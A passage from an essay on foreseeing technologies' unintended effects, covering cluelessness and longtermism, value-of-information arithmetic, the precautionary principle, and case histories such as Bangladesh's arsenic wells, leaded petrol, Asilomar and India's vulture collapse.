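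Greaves therefore concedes that nobody can know which act will turn out better. But decisions rest on expected value, which is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. Helping somebody across the road might lead to a dictator in the twenty-second century, but not helping might too. Since there is no reason to think either is more likely, the two possibilities get equal probabilities and cancel out when the two acts are compared.

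Lenman had objected that this relies on the principle of indifference, the rule that possibilities get equal probabilities when no evidence favours any of them. The rule can give contradictory answers. The chance that a book of unknown colour is red could be one half (if the possibilities are red and not red) or one in ten (if the possibilities are ten colours). Greaves replies that this refutes only an unrestricted version of the rule. Everyone uses some version of it, for instance when they know nothing about a coin and give it an even chance of landing heads.

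Greaves thinks a different kind of case, which she calls complex cluelessness, is a real problem. Insecticide-treated bednets prevent children from dying of malaria, but they may also change population size and how much citizens press their governments to provide health care. There are serious arguments both that these effects are good and that they are bad, and nobody knows how to weigh them against each other. The principle of indifference doesn't help, because the arguments on each side are different in kind and don't mirror each other. *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* disputes this division into simple and complex cases and holds that the problem is worse than Greaves thinks.

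A technology's side effects usually resemble those of bednets in that they tend to go in particular directions. A dam, for example, changes salt levels, snail populations and migration in particular ways, so planners can't dismiss those effects as equally likely to go either way, but they can study them.

DiGiovanni (2026) argues in *Cluelessness* that people understand the remote outcomes of their acts too vaguely, and are unaware of too many of them, to say that any act is better than another for the universe as a whole. Aldred and Tremlett (2026) report in *Results* on a competition for the best criticism of this argument. None of the 76 essays significantly changed the minds of the three judges, though DiGiovanni was one of them.

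One response is to leave out the effects we are clueless about and decide based on the rest. *Bracketing Cluelessness*, by Kollin, Clifton and colleagues, develops formal rules for doing this. *Consequentialism and Cluelessness* offers another response, arguing that unseen high stakes don't undermine ordinary judgements of expected value.

Tarsney considers longtermism, the view that what we ought to do depends mainly on effects in the very distant future, and compares two ways to spend $1 million. Public health spending buys about 10,000 years of healthy life. Spending to prevent human extinction raises the chance that humanity survives the next thousand years by perhaps two in a hundred trillion. Each year after that, there is some chance r that an unrelated event wipes out the difference the money made. The chance that the difference lasts t more years is roughly e^(−rt), so r works like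 a discount rate.

In Tarsney's more expansive model, humanity eventually settles other star systems, and the second option is better if r is below a certain threshold. The published version, *The epistemic challenge to longtermism*, puts that threshold at about 0.000135, or one chance in 7,400 each year. Tarsney concludes that allowing for uncertainty about the models strengthens the case for longtermism, but that on some plausible assumptions the case then depends on tiny probabilities of enormous benefits.

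The same arithmetic gives a more reassuring result for ordinary technologies. If a dam causes a steady harm each year, and there is a 2 percent chance each year that something ends it, the expected total is 50 years' worth of harm. About 86 percent of that falls within the first century, so a forecaster can account for most of it without looking a thousand years ahead.

DiGiovanni's argument also allows for such forecasts. He accepts that people can judge effects on a limited scale if they understand the mechanisms well and have a record of success in similar cases. People can meet those conditions when forecasting whether disease will spread beside a reservoir, but not when forecasting whether the reservoir will make all of future history better. Cluelessness is therefore a weak objection to looking for particular harms, though a strong one to claims about a technology's total effect.

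### Hirschman's warning about perversity

People can also be too sure that a reform will backfire. In *The Rhetoric of Reaction* (1991), the economist Albert Hirschman studied two centuries of arguments against political change, from the French Revolution to the welfare state. Opponents repeatedly used three arguments: that a reform would worsen the problem it was meant to solve (perversity), that it would change nothing (futility), or that it would endanger something valuable that people already had (jeopardy).

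Hirschman accepted that reforms can have perverse results, but he thought people claim this far too readily, because the argument lets them oppose a reform while agreeing with its aims. He also noticed that the perversity and futility arguments are hard to reconcile, since reforms that can't change a society at all can hardly make it reliably worse. And he found that reformers have stock arguments of their own, such as the claim that disaster will follow unless people act at once.

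Hirschman's history is a reason to ask how large a claimed effect is, but it can't refute any particular warning, because a clichéd argument can still be correct. People do drive more when their cars are efficient, for example, but most estimates of this rebound are too small for such cars to increase energy use. Forrester's claim that policies which help at first usually do harm later is the kind of generalisation that Hirschman distrusted.

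### Jonas and the duty to look

In *The Imperative of Responsibility* (1979), the philosopher Hans Jonas argued that older moral theories could concentrate on nearby people and immediate results because human power reached no further. Modern technology can damage the living conditions of people who don't yet exist. Jonas concluded that we have a duty to study remote effects and to admit how little we know about them, because our power to act has outgrown our power to predict.

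When predictions conflict and the stakes are very high, Jonas wanted people to give more weight to the bad prediction than to the good one, and never to gamble with the survival of humanity. He also thought it unfair to mock alarmists when the harm they warned of doesn't happen, because they gave the warning to prevent it. Such warnings are intended to be self-defeating predictions in Merton's sense.

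The duty to study is easier to defend than the rule about bad predictions. People can nearly always imagine a catastrophe, often on both sides of a decision. For example, a new crop might damage an ecosystem, but without it there might be a famine. Jonas's rule doesn't settle which prediction should take priority. Jonas also didn't say how much study is enough, and a duty to study everything would leave no time for anything else.

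### What a forecast is worth

People can use decision theory to estimate how much a forecast is worth, at least when they can put rough numbers on the outcomes. Suppose a measure yields a benefit of 100 but has a 10 percent chance of causing a loss of 2,000 later. Adopting it without further study has an expected value of 100 − (0.1 × 2,000) = −100. Rejecting it has a value of 0, so officials who know nothing more should reject it, even though it would be harmless nine times out of ten.

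Now suppose they can order a study first. If the measure is harmful, the study has a 70 percent chance of detecting this. If it is harmless, the study has a 90 percent chance of clearing it. Officials adopt the measure only if the study clears it. Out of 100 such measures:

- 81 are harmless and cleared, and each yields 100.
- 9 are harmless but set off a false alarm, so officials reject them and gain nothing.
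- 7 are harmful and detected, so officials reject them too.
- 3 are harmful but cleared, and each costs 1,900 (the loss of 2,000 minus the benefit of 100).

The average is (81 × 100 − 3 × 1,900) / 100 = 24. The study raises the value of the best policy from 0 to 24, so it is worth buying at any price below 24. A perfect study would be worth 90.

In this example, 9 of the 16 alarms are false. Officials who judged the researchers by their false alarms might stop listening to them, and would be worse off as a result. Each missed harm causes as much loss as 19 false alarms. If the study detected less than about 57 percent of harmful measures, it would be worthless, because even the measures it cleared would be too risky to adopt.

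This follows from the general rule that information has value only if it could change what somebody does. Adopting the measure makes sense when the chance of harm is below 5 percent, since 5 percent of 2,000 is 100. A clear result from the study lowers the chance from 10 percent to 3.6 percent (3 cases out of 84), which is enough to change the decision. The same study can be worth much more, or nothing, if the initial chance of harm is different.

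| Initial chance of harm | Best value without the study | Best value with it | Most the study is worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 percent | 90 | 90 | 0 |
| 1 percent | 80 | 83.4 | 3.4 |
| 2 percent | 60 | 76.8 | 16.8 |
| 5 percent | 0 | 57 | 57 |
| 10 percent | 0 | 24 | 24 |
| 20 percent | 0 | 0 | 0 |

At 0.5 percent, officials should adopt the measure even if the study warns of harm, and at 20 percent they should reject it even if the study finds none. The study is most valuable at 5 percent, where officials have the least reason to prefer either choice.

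The table also partly answers the objection that nobody knows the probabilities. Following the study's advice is better than adopting or rejecting the technology without a study whenever the chance of harm is between about 0.75 and 13.6 percent. Experts whose estimates differ within that range can still agree to order the study if it costs little enough. But they need some idea of how often such studies are right, which depends on measurements of forecasting skill.

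Delay complicates the calculation because economists usually discount future losses, counting a loss as smaller the later it comes. At a discount rate of 3 percent a year, the loss of 2,000 counts as only about 456 if it arrives after 50 years. Adopting the measure without a forecast is then worth about 54 instead of −100. The value becomes positive at discount rates above about 1.4 percent, so two officials who agree on every fact can still reach opposite decisions if they disagree about how much a later generation's losses count.

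Decision-makers have underused forecasts partly because the forecasts don't show how a decision would affect the outcome, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND report by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026). The report recommends making conditional forecasts and choosing in advance the observable signs that would prompt officials to reconsider a plan.

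### Waiting, correcting and precaution

Officials may also be able to wait. In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher analysed the choice between preserving a natural area and irreversibly developing it. They showed that an irreversible project can be a mistake even if its expected value is positive, because going ahead gives up the chance to use what people learn later.

Suppose the chance of harm in the example is only 2 percent, so that adopting the measure now is worth 60 on average. Waiting ten years would give up 30 of the benefit but reveal for certain whether the measure is harmful. Officials would then adopt it only in the 98 percent of cases where it is harmless and gain 70, for an average of 68.6. Waiting is therefore better, even though adopting now has a positive expected value. If they waited and learned nothing, the measure would be worth only 30, so being able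 to learn is worth 38.6. Arrow and Fisher called this the quasi-option value.

Waiting is useless, however, if people can learn about the harm only by using the technology, as Collingridge feared. Waiting can also do irreversible harm, since a vaccine that comes ten years late won't help those who have died. In such cases it may be better to adopt the technology in a form that people can correct. Suppose the chance of harm is 10 percent and a correctable version limits the loss to 200 instead of 2,000. Adopting it without any study is worth 100 − 20 = 80. Even if its benefit were only 80 instead of 100, it would be worth 60, well above the 24 from studying the original. This is a good argument for Collingridge's remedy, but it assumes that somebody notices the harm in time.

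The precautionary principle is the best-known attempt to turn such reasoning into policy, and people disagree about it partly because it has several versions. The Rio Declaration, which governments adopted at a 1992 United Nations conference, states a mild version, that lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against a threat of serious or irreversible damage. This is hard to dispute, since a 10 percent chance of losing 2,000 matters even before anyone has proved that the loss will happen.

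Stronger versions of the precautionary principle, such as the 1998 Wingspread Statement by a group of scientists, lawyers and activists, put the burden of proof on whoever wants to introduce a technology. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein objects that a strong principle forbids everything, including precaution, because every option carries some risk. In the worked example, a measure that the study cleared still has a 3.6 percent chance of causing harm. A regulator who demanded proof of safety would reject it and lose the expected gain.

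The case for strong precaution gets stronger as the possible loss grows. If the loss were 20,000 instead of 2,000, a study would have to detect about 96 percent of harmful measures before officials could safely rely on it. Few people would trust a forecast of a new technology's distant effects to detect that many. This supports something like Jonas's refusal to gamble when the loss would be catastrophic and permanent, but not for every new product. Sunstein also accepts special precautions against catastrophe.

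Precautionary decisions still have to account for the harms of the alternative. *Social Control of Technological Risks* attributes about 35 early deaths and a projected 4,000 later cancer deaths to the 1986 Chernobyl reactor disaster. It also cites an estimate that pollution from American coal-fired power stations killed 13,200 people in 2010 alone. A country that avoided nuclear power for safety and burned coal instead may therefore have chosen the more dangerous option. The comparison doesn't settle the case for nuclear power, because it leaves out long-lived waste and the possible diversion of material into weapons, which the article describes as the most serious unresolved risks.

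## What case histories show about early warnings

How much officials should trust a warning depends on how often warnings turn out to be right. Most of the evidence people cite comes from case histories, which trace a harm back to whoever first noticed it. Three well-documented cases concern village wells, leaded petrol and genetic engineering.

| | Tube wells in Bangladesh | Leaded petrol | Recombinant DNA |
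|---|---|---|---|
| Aim | Prevent diarrhoeal disease | Stop engine knock | Study genes |
| First warning | 1983, from skin disease in neighbouring India | 1922, from an American government scientist | 1971, from a fellow biologist |
| Who held the knowledge | Doctors and chemists in Calcutta | Specialists in industrial poisoning | The researchers themselves |
| Main action | National well testing from 2000 | US limits from the 1970s, last sales in 2021 | Voluntary pause in 1974, rules in 1976 |
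| Delay | About 17 years | About 50 years in the US, 99 worldwide | About 3 years |

### Tube wells in Bangladesh

Until the 1970s many villagers in Bangladesh drank from ponds, and bacteria in the water killed many infants and young children. *Contamination of drinking-water by arsenic in Bangladesh* (Smith, Lingas and Rahman) describes how UNICEF helped the government install tube wells, which are narrow pipes sunk into the ground with a hand pump on top. The wells were cheap and popular, and private firms soon installed millions more. By the early 1990s, 95 percent of rural Bangladeshis used them, according to Caldwell (2002).

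The sediment under much of the country contains natural arsenic, which dissolves into the shallow groundwater and has no taste or smell. Nobody tested the new wells for it, because standard water tests at the time did not include arsenic.

In 1983 K. C. Saha, a dermatologist in Calcutta, found patients with discoloured skin and hard growths on their palms and soles, which are typical of arsenic poisoning. The patients came from West Bengal, India, and drank from tube wells. By 1987 doctors had also seen patients from Bangladesh, and in 1988 the World Health Organization's *Bulletin* published a report on the West Bengal cases. Yet *Toxic torts*, by Atkins, Hassan and Dunn, recounts that when the British Geological Survey studied Bangladesh's groundwater in 1992, it tested for 31 trace elements but not arsenic. Officials confirmed arsenic in Bangladeshi wells in 1993. National testing began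 only in 2000, and by 2003 workers had tested 4.94 million wells and marked each as safe or unsafe.

Arsenic usually takes about ten years to cause skin disease and more than twenty to cause cancer. Illness was therefore bound to be a late warning, but a chemist could have found the arsenic as soon as the well was dug.

People still disagree about whether anyone should have foreseen the arsenic problem in Bangladesh. In WaterWorld's *UNICEF responds to report on arsenic in Bangladesh*, UNICEF said that nobody could have predicted it in the 1970s. According to Atkins and colleagues, UNICEF also argued that geologists had never found arsenic in that kind of formation. But an unnamed WHO official told The Daily Star (2002), a Bangladeshi newspaper, that anyone who knew the map of the region should have seen the danger at once. UNICEF's defence is believable for the 1970s but much weaker after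 1988, because by then doctors had described arsenic poisoning just across the border, in the same river delta.

A Bangladeshi carpenter named Binod Sutradhar sued the British Geological Survey's parent body for failing to test for arsenic. In 2006 the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, threw out the claim. According to a summary of *Sutradhar v Natural Environment Research Council* in the legal database InforMEA, the Survey had no connection with the drinking-water programme and owed Bangladeshis no duty to test anything. Negligence would also have been hard to prove, according to the summary, because the Survey had only followed "the current orthodoxy". The ruling was about legal responsibility and did not settle whether anyone could have foreseen the harm.

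Tube wells also complicate David Collingridge's advice to prefer small, cheap technologies because people can correct them more easily. The wells were small and cheap, so millions were soon in private hands. *Arsenic in tube well water in Bangladesh* (Flanagan, Johnston and Zheng, 2012) compared places in Comilla district with and without a safe-water programme. In those without one, the share of people drinking arsenic-safe water fell from 93 percent in 2007 to 83 percent in 2009, perhaps because households kept sinking new shallow wells.

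Bangladesh allows 50 micrograms of arsenic per litre of drinking water, five times the WHO guideline. State of the Planet (2025), a news site at Columbia University, reports that 50 million people have drunk water above the guideline. Exposure has fallen since 2000. About 25 percent of samples in a national survey exceeded the Bangladeshi limit that year, compared with 13 percent in 2009, though the later survey sampled water in homes instead of at the well. In 2019, 17.5 million people, or 11.8 percent, still drank water above the limit, according to the Bangladesh Bureau of Statistics (2021).

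Estimates of deaths from arsenic in Bangladesh's drinking water vary widely. Lokuge, Smith and colleagues (2004), in *The Effect of Arsenic Mitigation Interventions on Disease Burden in Bangladesh*, put them at 9,136 a year. Flanagan and colleagues calculated about 43,000, or roughly one adult death in 18, but up to 19,000 of these were among people whose water was within the national limit, some of whom may have drunk water with more arsenic in the past. Columbia Mailman School of Public Health's *One in Five Deaths in Bangladesh Linked to Arsenic* gives a far higher share, but it applies results from one district to the whole country.

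Those results came from the Health Effects of Arsenic Longitudinal Study, which has followed nearly 12,000 adults in Araihazar, near Dhaka, since 2000. NIH's *Arsenic reduction linked to lower risk of death* (2025) reports its latest findings. Researchers measured arsenic in the participants' urine up to six times by 2018 and recorded deaths until 2022. Average levels fell from 283 to 132 micrograms per gram of creatinine (a substance used to correct for diluted urine). For each drop of 200 micrograms per gram, the risk of dying from chronic disease was 22 percent lower. People whose levels fell from high to low were half as likely to die of chronic disease as those whose levels stayed high, and about as likely as those whose levels had always been low.

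The researchers did not randomly assign people to cleaner water, so those who switched wells may have differed in other ways, although the researchers adjusted for age, sex, education, weight and smoking. If the effect is real, much of the danger was reversible even after years of exposure, which makes the delay before testing look more harmful.

The wells also brought some of the expected benefits. Atkins and colleagues credit clean water with at least part of the fall in infant deaths from 151 per thousand births in 1960 to 83 in 1996. A fair comparison is therefore with a programme of tested wells, because without wells people would have kept drinking from ponds. In a 2025 survey reported in UNICEF's *Data on the situation of children in Bangladesh*, 85 percent of people still had faecal bacteria in their water by the time they drank it.

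### Leaded petrol

In 1921 engineers at General Motors discovered that a little tetraethyl lead in petrol stops knock, the uneven burning that wastes fuel and damages engines. William Mansfield Clark of the US Public Health Service warned in 1922 that lead from exhausts could threaten public health, but sales began in 1923. In October 1924 five workers died and dozens fell ill at a New Jersey refinery that made the additive. The manufacturer suspended sales, and in May 1925 the US Surgeon General held a hearing.

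An executive of the Ethyl Corporation, which sold the additive, called it a gift of God at the hearing. Yandell Henderson, a physiologist at Yale, thought it was a serious hazard. He predicted that year that lead poisoning would develop so gradually that nearly everyone would be using leaded petrol before the public or the government noticed.

The Surgeon General then appointed a committee of experts, who examined 252 men, including drivers and garage workers. In January 1926 the committee reported no good grounds for a ban, but warned that longer use might reveal harm and asked for more research at public expense. Congress never paid for it. Over the next four decades companies with an interest in lead funded most of the research, and their leading scientist, Robert Kehoe, maintained that small amounts of lead in the body were natural and harmless.

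The committee's study could hardly have found the main harm, because the committee looked for signs of poisoning in adult men after less than three years of exposure. The main harm was to children, who each lost a few IQ points, too few for a doctor to notice in any one child.

Clair Patterson, a geochemist in California, came across the problem by accident in the 1950s, when lead from the surroundings kept contaminating the rock samples he was using to work out the age of the Earth. In 1965 he argued that Americans carried about 100 times as much lead in their bodies as people naturally would. Kehoe had treated typical levels as natural because he found lead in everyone he tested, but by then industry had contaminated everyone. Patterson and two colleagues later measured lead in Greenland's ice, where each layer preserves a sample of past air. They found over 200 times as much lead in recent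 layers as in those from 800 BC, with the sharpest rise after 1940.

American regulators began to limit lead in petrol in the 1970s, partly because it ruined the catalytic converters that new cars needed to meet pollution rules. The average lead level in Americans' blood fell by 37 percent between 1976 and 1980, as refiners used less lead. The United States banned leaded petrol for road vehicles from 1996, and Algeria, the last country to sell it, stopped in July 2021. Many small aircraft still burn leaded fuel.

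In 2022 the researchers Michael McFarland, Matthew Hauer and Aaron Reuben estimated that childhood exposure to lead from petrol had lowered the IQ of the US population of 2015 by a total of about 824 million points, or 2.6 per person. People born in the late 1960s had lost nearly six points each on average. The researchers combined records of blood lead and petrol use with earlier studies of how IQ falls as lead rises. Those studies were not experiments, and poorer children tend to have both more lead in their blood and other disadvantages, so the total is much less certain than its three digits imply. Children were also exposed to lead from other sources. Bangladesh stopped using leaded petrol in 1999, yet UNICEF's 2025 survey found raised lead levels in 38 percent of children aged one to four.

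The companies' good faith is doubtful. Their aim was reasonable, and nobody wanted to harm children, but everyone at the hearing knew that lead was poisonous and disagreed only about whether exhaust contained enough of it to matter. The harm was unintended but anticipated, in the senses defined earlier.

Good faith also requires people to deal honestly with evidence of harm. When the US Bureau of Mines studied leaded exhaust in the 1920s, its agreement with the Ethyl Corporation gave the company the right to approve the results before publication. After Patterson's 1965 article, the oil industry stopped funding his work. The companies' claim to good faith got weaker with every decade of evidence. The experts of 1926, however, have a fair claim to it, because they asked for the research that might have proved them wrong.

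### Recombinant DNA and the Asilomar meeting

In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, was planning to put DNA from a monkey virus into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. The virus causes tumours in rodents. Robert Pollack, a cancer researcher, telephoned to object that the bacteria might escape and spread cancer, and Berg postponed the experiment. New methods soon made it easy to produce recombinant DNA, which combines DNA from different species. In July 1974 Berg and ten colleagues publicly asked scientists everywhere to put off the experiments that seemed most dangerous.

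About 140 people, most of them molecular biologists, met at Asilomar in California in February 1975. They agreed to resume most recombinant DNA research under safeguards that matched the estimated danger of each experiment. One safeguard was to use bacteria too weak to survive outside a laboratory. The US National Institutes of Health issued detailed rules based on this approach in 1976.

The epidemics and cancers that people feared from gene splicing never appeared. The precautions may have prevented them, but two kinds of evidence suggest there was little danger to begin with. In 1979 American government scientists reported that mice almost never became infected when fed or injected with *E. coli* carrying DNA from a virus that infects mice very easily. From about the same time, regulators relaxed the rules until most experiments needed only ordinary laboratory care, and gene splicing spread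 to thousands of laboratories. If the rules had been holding back a common hazard, accidents should have followed, but the feared harms still did not appear.

A rare hazard is harder to rule out. After a million experiments without an accident, one can be 95 percent confident that the risk per experiment is below about three in a million, assuming that all the experiments are equally risky and that somebody would notice an accident. Even a risk that small would matter if an accident could cause an epidemic. The relaxed rules are also weak evidence about the safety of work on dangerous microbes, because regulators kept strict precautions for that work.

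For ordinary experiments, then, the warning was probably a false alarm, but it did little harm because the pause lasted only about seven months and regulators could loosen the rules as evidence came in. Scientists acted quickly because those who saw the possible danger were also running the experiments, but they lacked expertise in infectious disease. When specialists in that field met molecular biologists at Falmouth, Massachusetts, in 1977, the group concluded that the laboratory strain of *E. coli* was very unlikely to start an epidemic. Consulting those specialists earlier might have prevented some of the alarm.

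### The "Late lessons" reports

The best-known collection of such histories is *Late lessons from early warnings*, which the European Environment Agency published in two volumes. The first, from 2001, has 14 cases, including asbestos, overfishing, mad cow disease and chlorofluorocarbons. The second, from 2013, added about 20 more, including leaded petrol and some that were still unresolved, such as mobile phones and nanotechnology.

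For the first volume, the editors chose 14 hazards that scientists by then understood well enough for governments' handling of them to be judged. *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, which Hansen and Tickner wrote for the second volume, describes all 14 as missed warnings. The editors had invited industry to suggest cases of needless precaution, but no suitable ones emerged.

The volumes describe several recurring failings. Regulators often took a lack of evidence as evidence of safety, and then did not monitor the product once it was in use. They relied on a narrow range of specialists and neglected what workers and local people knew. In 1898 Lucy Deane, a British factory inspector, reported that asbestos dust was harming workers, but Britain did not ban the last kinds of asbestos until 1999. Regulators also seldom compared a product with its alternatives. For example, several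 countries replaced lead in petrol with a chemical called MTBE, which leaked into groundwater. The histories of tube wells and leaded petrol show the same failings.

### A review of 88 alleged false alarms

Critics of precaution say it leads governments to regulate many harmless things. Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner (2007), in *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health*, tested this claim by looking for alleged examples in the literature and in interviews with experts. They found 88, most from a few books and articles.

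They counted a case as a false alarm only if a regulator had acted against a suspected risk and later evidence gave at least "high confidence", meaning a probability of 67 percent or more, that the risk did not exist. They relied first on international scientific panels to judge the evidence, then on national bodies, and on individual studies only where there was neither. Hansen and Tickner's later chapter lists how they classified every case.

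| Category | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Real risk | 28 | Acid rain |
| Evidence still unsettled | 32 | Mobile phones |
| Alarm, but no regulation | 11 | MMR vaccine and autism |
| Critics considered only part of the risk | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Trade-off between two risks | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
| False alarm | 4 | Saccharin |

The sweetener saccharin carried a cancer warning in the United States from 1977 because it caused bladder tumours in rats. Scientists later found that the mechanism probably doesn't operate in people. The other three false alarms concerned irradiated food, a maize disease that did less damage in 1971 than officials had feared, and swine flu.

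The swine flu case began in January 1976, when soldiers at an American army base caught a strain that resembled the deadly influenza of 1918. President Gerald Ford decided to vaccinate the whole population. About 40 million people received the vaccine before officials suspended the programme in December, because it seemed to cause a rare nerve disorder in about one in every 100,000 to 200,000 recipients. The epidemic never came. Hansen and Tickner think the decision may still have been reasonable, given how many lives seemed to be at stake. But one adviser had proposed making the vaccine and storing it until there were clearer signs of an epidemic, and the committee never properly discussed the proposal.

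Hansen and Tickner conclude that false alarms are "few and far between" compared with missed warnings, but their numbers don't establish this. Of the 32 cases they classed as either real risks or false alarms, 4 were false alarms, or about 13 percent. They left another 32 cases unsettled. If regulators had acted in all of those cases and every risk had turned out to be imaginary, the share would be 36 out of 64, or 56 percent.

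The standard of proof also makes false alarms hard to confirm, because it is difficult to prove that a substance is harmless. When the chapter appeared, the WHO's cancer agency had classified only one substance as "probably not carcinogenic to humans". If a regulator bans a product early, scientists may never collect the evidence that would clear it.

In *Regulatory False Positives*, Cox (2007) makes the opposite complaint, that risks were too easily classed as real. He objects that Hansen and colleagues treated uncertain statistical links as proven causes, and regulators' deliberately cautious assumptions as facts. Under such criteria, an imaginary risk could be classed as real. Hansen and Tickner accept that other researchers might sort the cases somewhat differently, but they stand by the main result. Some of their choices do look odd, such as listing mad cow disease as unsettled when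 the agency's first volume had presented it as a missed warning.

The review also measures needless regulation rather than mistaken warnings. Hansen and Tickner did not count the false claim that the MMR vaccine causes autism, which led many British parents to refuse the vaccine, because no regulator acted on it. Their list also does not include the rules on recombinant DNA research, which may have been a better example of needless regulation than some of the four cases they accepted.

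### Selection and hindsight

People who work backwards from a disaster will usually find that somebody warned of it, because people warn of a great many things. Suppose specialists issue 1,000 warnings and 20 disasters follow, 18 of which they had warned about. Then 90 percent of the disasters had an early warning, but only 1.8 percent of the warnings came true. Only the second figure shows how far to trust the next warning, and case histories can't supply it because nobody kept a list of the warnings that didn't come true.

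The recurring findings in *Late lessons* have a similar weakness, because the first volume doesn't compare its cases with products that turned out to be safe. Lax monitoring and regulators who were too close to industry may well have made disasters more likely, but these failings may have been just as common with safe products.

Knowing the outcome also changes how people judge a warning. In 1995 Kim Kamin and Jeffrey Rachlinski asked volunteers about a city that could have paid for a precaution against flooding. Among those who had to decide in advance, 24 percent thought the precaution worthwhile. Others were told that the flood had happened, and 57 percent of them judged the city negligent for not taking the precaution. Telling people to ignore hindsight made almost no difference. The WHO official who thought the arsenic should have been obvious from a map was speaking in 2002, after surveys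 had shown where it was.

The length of a delay depends on which warning a historian counts as the first. In Bangladesh, national testing for arsenic began in 2000, which was 17 years after Saha's first patients in India, 13 years after doctors had identified patients from Bangladesh, and 7 years after officials confirmed arsenic in a Bangladeshi well. Counting from 1983 makes the authorities look slowest, but the evidence then was a few people with a skin disease in another country.

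Researchers could avoid much of this bias by collecting every warning that specialists published in a given year, before anyone knew which would come true, and following them all for several decades. The review of 88 cases comes closest, since it began with alarms instead of disasters. But most of those alarms came from writers looking for examples of overreaction, so the sample was biased.

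## Cases where the unintended effect has been measured

A case history can show who gave a warning, but it rarely shows how much harm a technology did, because other things were changing at the same time. If deaths rise after a product goes on sale, an epidemic or a bad harvest may be the cause. Researchers can often separate the technology's effect from other causes if they find a suitable comparison group. They have found a good one for a painkiller given to Indian cattle, but they have had to rely mostly on models for cleaner ship fuel and corn ethanol.

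### A cattle painkiller and India's vultures

Doctors have prescribed the painkiller diclofenac since the 1970s. After a patent expired in the early 1990s, Indian companies sold cheap versions, and from 1994 farmers gave them to sick cattle. The drug did not harm the cattle, but vultures that fed on the carcasses of treated animals died of kidney failure within weeks. India may once have had more than 50 million vultures, and over 95 percent of them disappeared within a few years.

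The vultures had kept the countryside clean. Hindus don't eat cows, and Muslims don't eat animals that die without halal slaughter, so India has millions of carcasses to dispose of each year. Vultures can strip a cow to the bone in 40 minutes. Dogs and rats leave flesh behind to rot, and they spread diseases such as rabies. Some farmers also began dumping carcasses in rivers.

Frank and Sudarshan (2024), in *The Social Costs of Keystone Species Collapse*, estimated how many people died as a result. They used a method called difference-in-differences:

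effect = change in affected places − change in unaffected places

Suppose the yearly death rate rises from 10 to 10.3 per 1,000 people in districts that used to have many vultures, and falls from 11 to 10.8 in districts that had few. The estimated effect is 0.3 − (−0.2), or 0.5 deaths per 1,000. The two groups can start with different death rates because the method compares only the changes. It assumes that the rates would have changed by the same amount if the vultures had survived. Researchers can't test this "parallel trends" assumption directly, but they can check whether death rates in the two groups followed similar trends before the vultures died off, as they did in India from 1988 to 1993.

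Nobody had counted vultures across India before the collapse, so Frank and Sudarshan used maps of where each species can live and classed the most suitable two-thirds of districts as vulture habitat. They tested this method on several hundred North American bird species for which they had both maps and counts, and the maps predicted the counts well.

Frank and Sudarshan's main sample has 153 districts with complete death records from 1988 to 2005. In the last six of those years, the death rate in vulture country was 0.48 per 1,000 higher than expected from the comparison districts, or 4.7 percent of the earlier national rate of 10.2. They convert this into 104,386 extra deaths a year in a population of 430 million. It is unclear how, because 0.48 per 1,000 of 430 million people is about 206,000. The lower figure would fit if only about half of those people lived in vulture country, but the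 main text doesn't explain the difference.

The estimate also has a wide margin of error. Its 95 percent range runs from about 0.17 to 0.79 per 1,000, which corresponds to roughly 36,000 to 173,000 deaths on the same conversion. It depends, too, on how one allows for other changes in each Indian state, such as better registration of deaths:

| Sample | Allowance for other changes | Extra deaths per 1,000, 2000–2005 |
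|---|---|---|
| 153 districts | By large region only | 1.26 |
| 153 districts | A steady trend for each state | 0.48 |
| 153 districts | Any yearly change in each state | 0.40 |
| Up to 324 districts | By large region only | 0.68–0.72 |
| Up to 324 districts | Either kind of state allowance | 0.16–0.26, too imprecise to rule out zero |

The result for towns is more robust. The increase there stays above 0.6 per 1,000 in the larger sample even with the state allowances, as we would expect if carcass dumps on the edge of crowded towns caused most of the harm. Faecal bacteria in urban water more than doubled in vulture areas, and national sales of rabies vaccine rose sharply after 1996. The evidence about dogs is weaker because officials first counted strays systematically in 2012, so earlier numbers are unknown.

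The death registers missed about half of all deaths. This distorts the comparison only if registration improved faster in one group of districts than in the other. The comparison districts also had a few vultures to lose, so the method probably understates the harm. The evidence that the collapse killed people is strong, but the estimate of 104,386 deaths is much too precise.

Nobody predicted this effect. Until scientists connected the drug with the dying birds in 2004, people suspected a new disease, pesticides or deliberate poisoning. The drug was safe for people and cattle, and only testing it on vultures could have shown in advance that it was deadly to them. But anyone who knew how farmers disposed of dead cattle could easily have foreseen that carcasses would rot if the vultures disappeared. In 1996, field workers near Delhi reported that half the nesting pairs in one national park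 had gone. The government banned diclofenac for animals ten years later, but many farmers went on using it illegally. Frank and Sudarshan suggest that regulators test new chemicals on keystone species, the ones an ecosystem depends on most.

### Cleaner fuel for ships

On 1 January 2020 the International Maritime Organization, the United Nations agency for shipping, cut the permitted sulphur content of ship fuel from 3.5 to 0.5 percent to protect people from air pollution. Ships' sulphur dioxide emissions fell by about 80 percent.

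Two years earlier, in *Cleaner fuels for ships provide public health benefits with climate tradeoffs*, Sofiev, Winebrake and colleagues (2018) had published forecasts for 2020 with and without the rule. They expected the rule to result in 137,000 fewer early deaths a year and 7.6 million fewer children with asthma. (One sentence in the paper gives 266,300 as the number of deaths avoided, but the paper's table shows that this is the number that would remain.) The forecast assumes that the risk of death rises in a straight line with pollution. If the line flattens at high pollution levels, as many researchers think, the benefit is considerably smaller.

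The limit on sulphur in ship fuel was also going to warm the planet, because sulphur pollution brightens clouds. Sulphur dioxide forms tiny sulphate particles, on which water condenses into cloud droplets. With more particles, the same water is divided among more, smaller droplets, and their total surface area grows with the cube root of their number. Doubling the number of droplets therefore increases the surface by about 26 percent, and the cloud reflects more sunlight. Smaller droplets are also slower to fall as rain, which can make clouds last longer, though the droplets may evaporate sooner. Ship exhaust had therefore been offsetting part of the warming from greenhouse gases.

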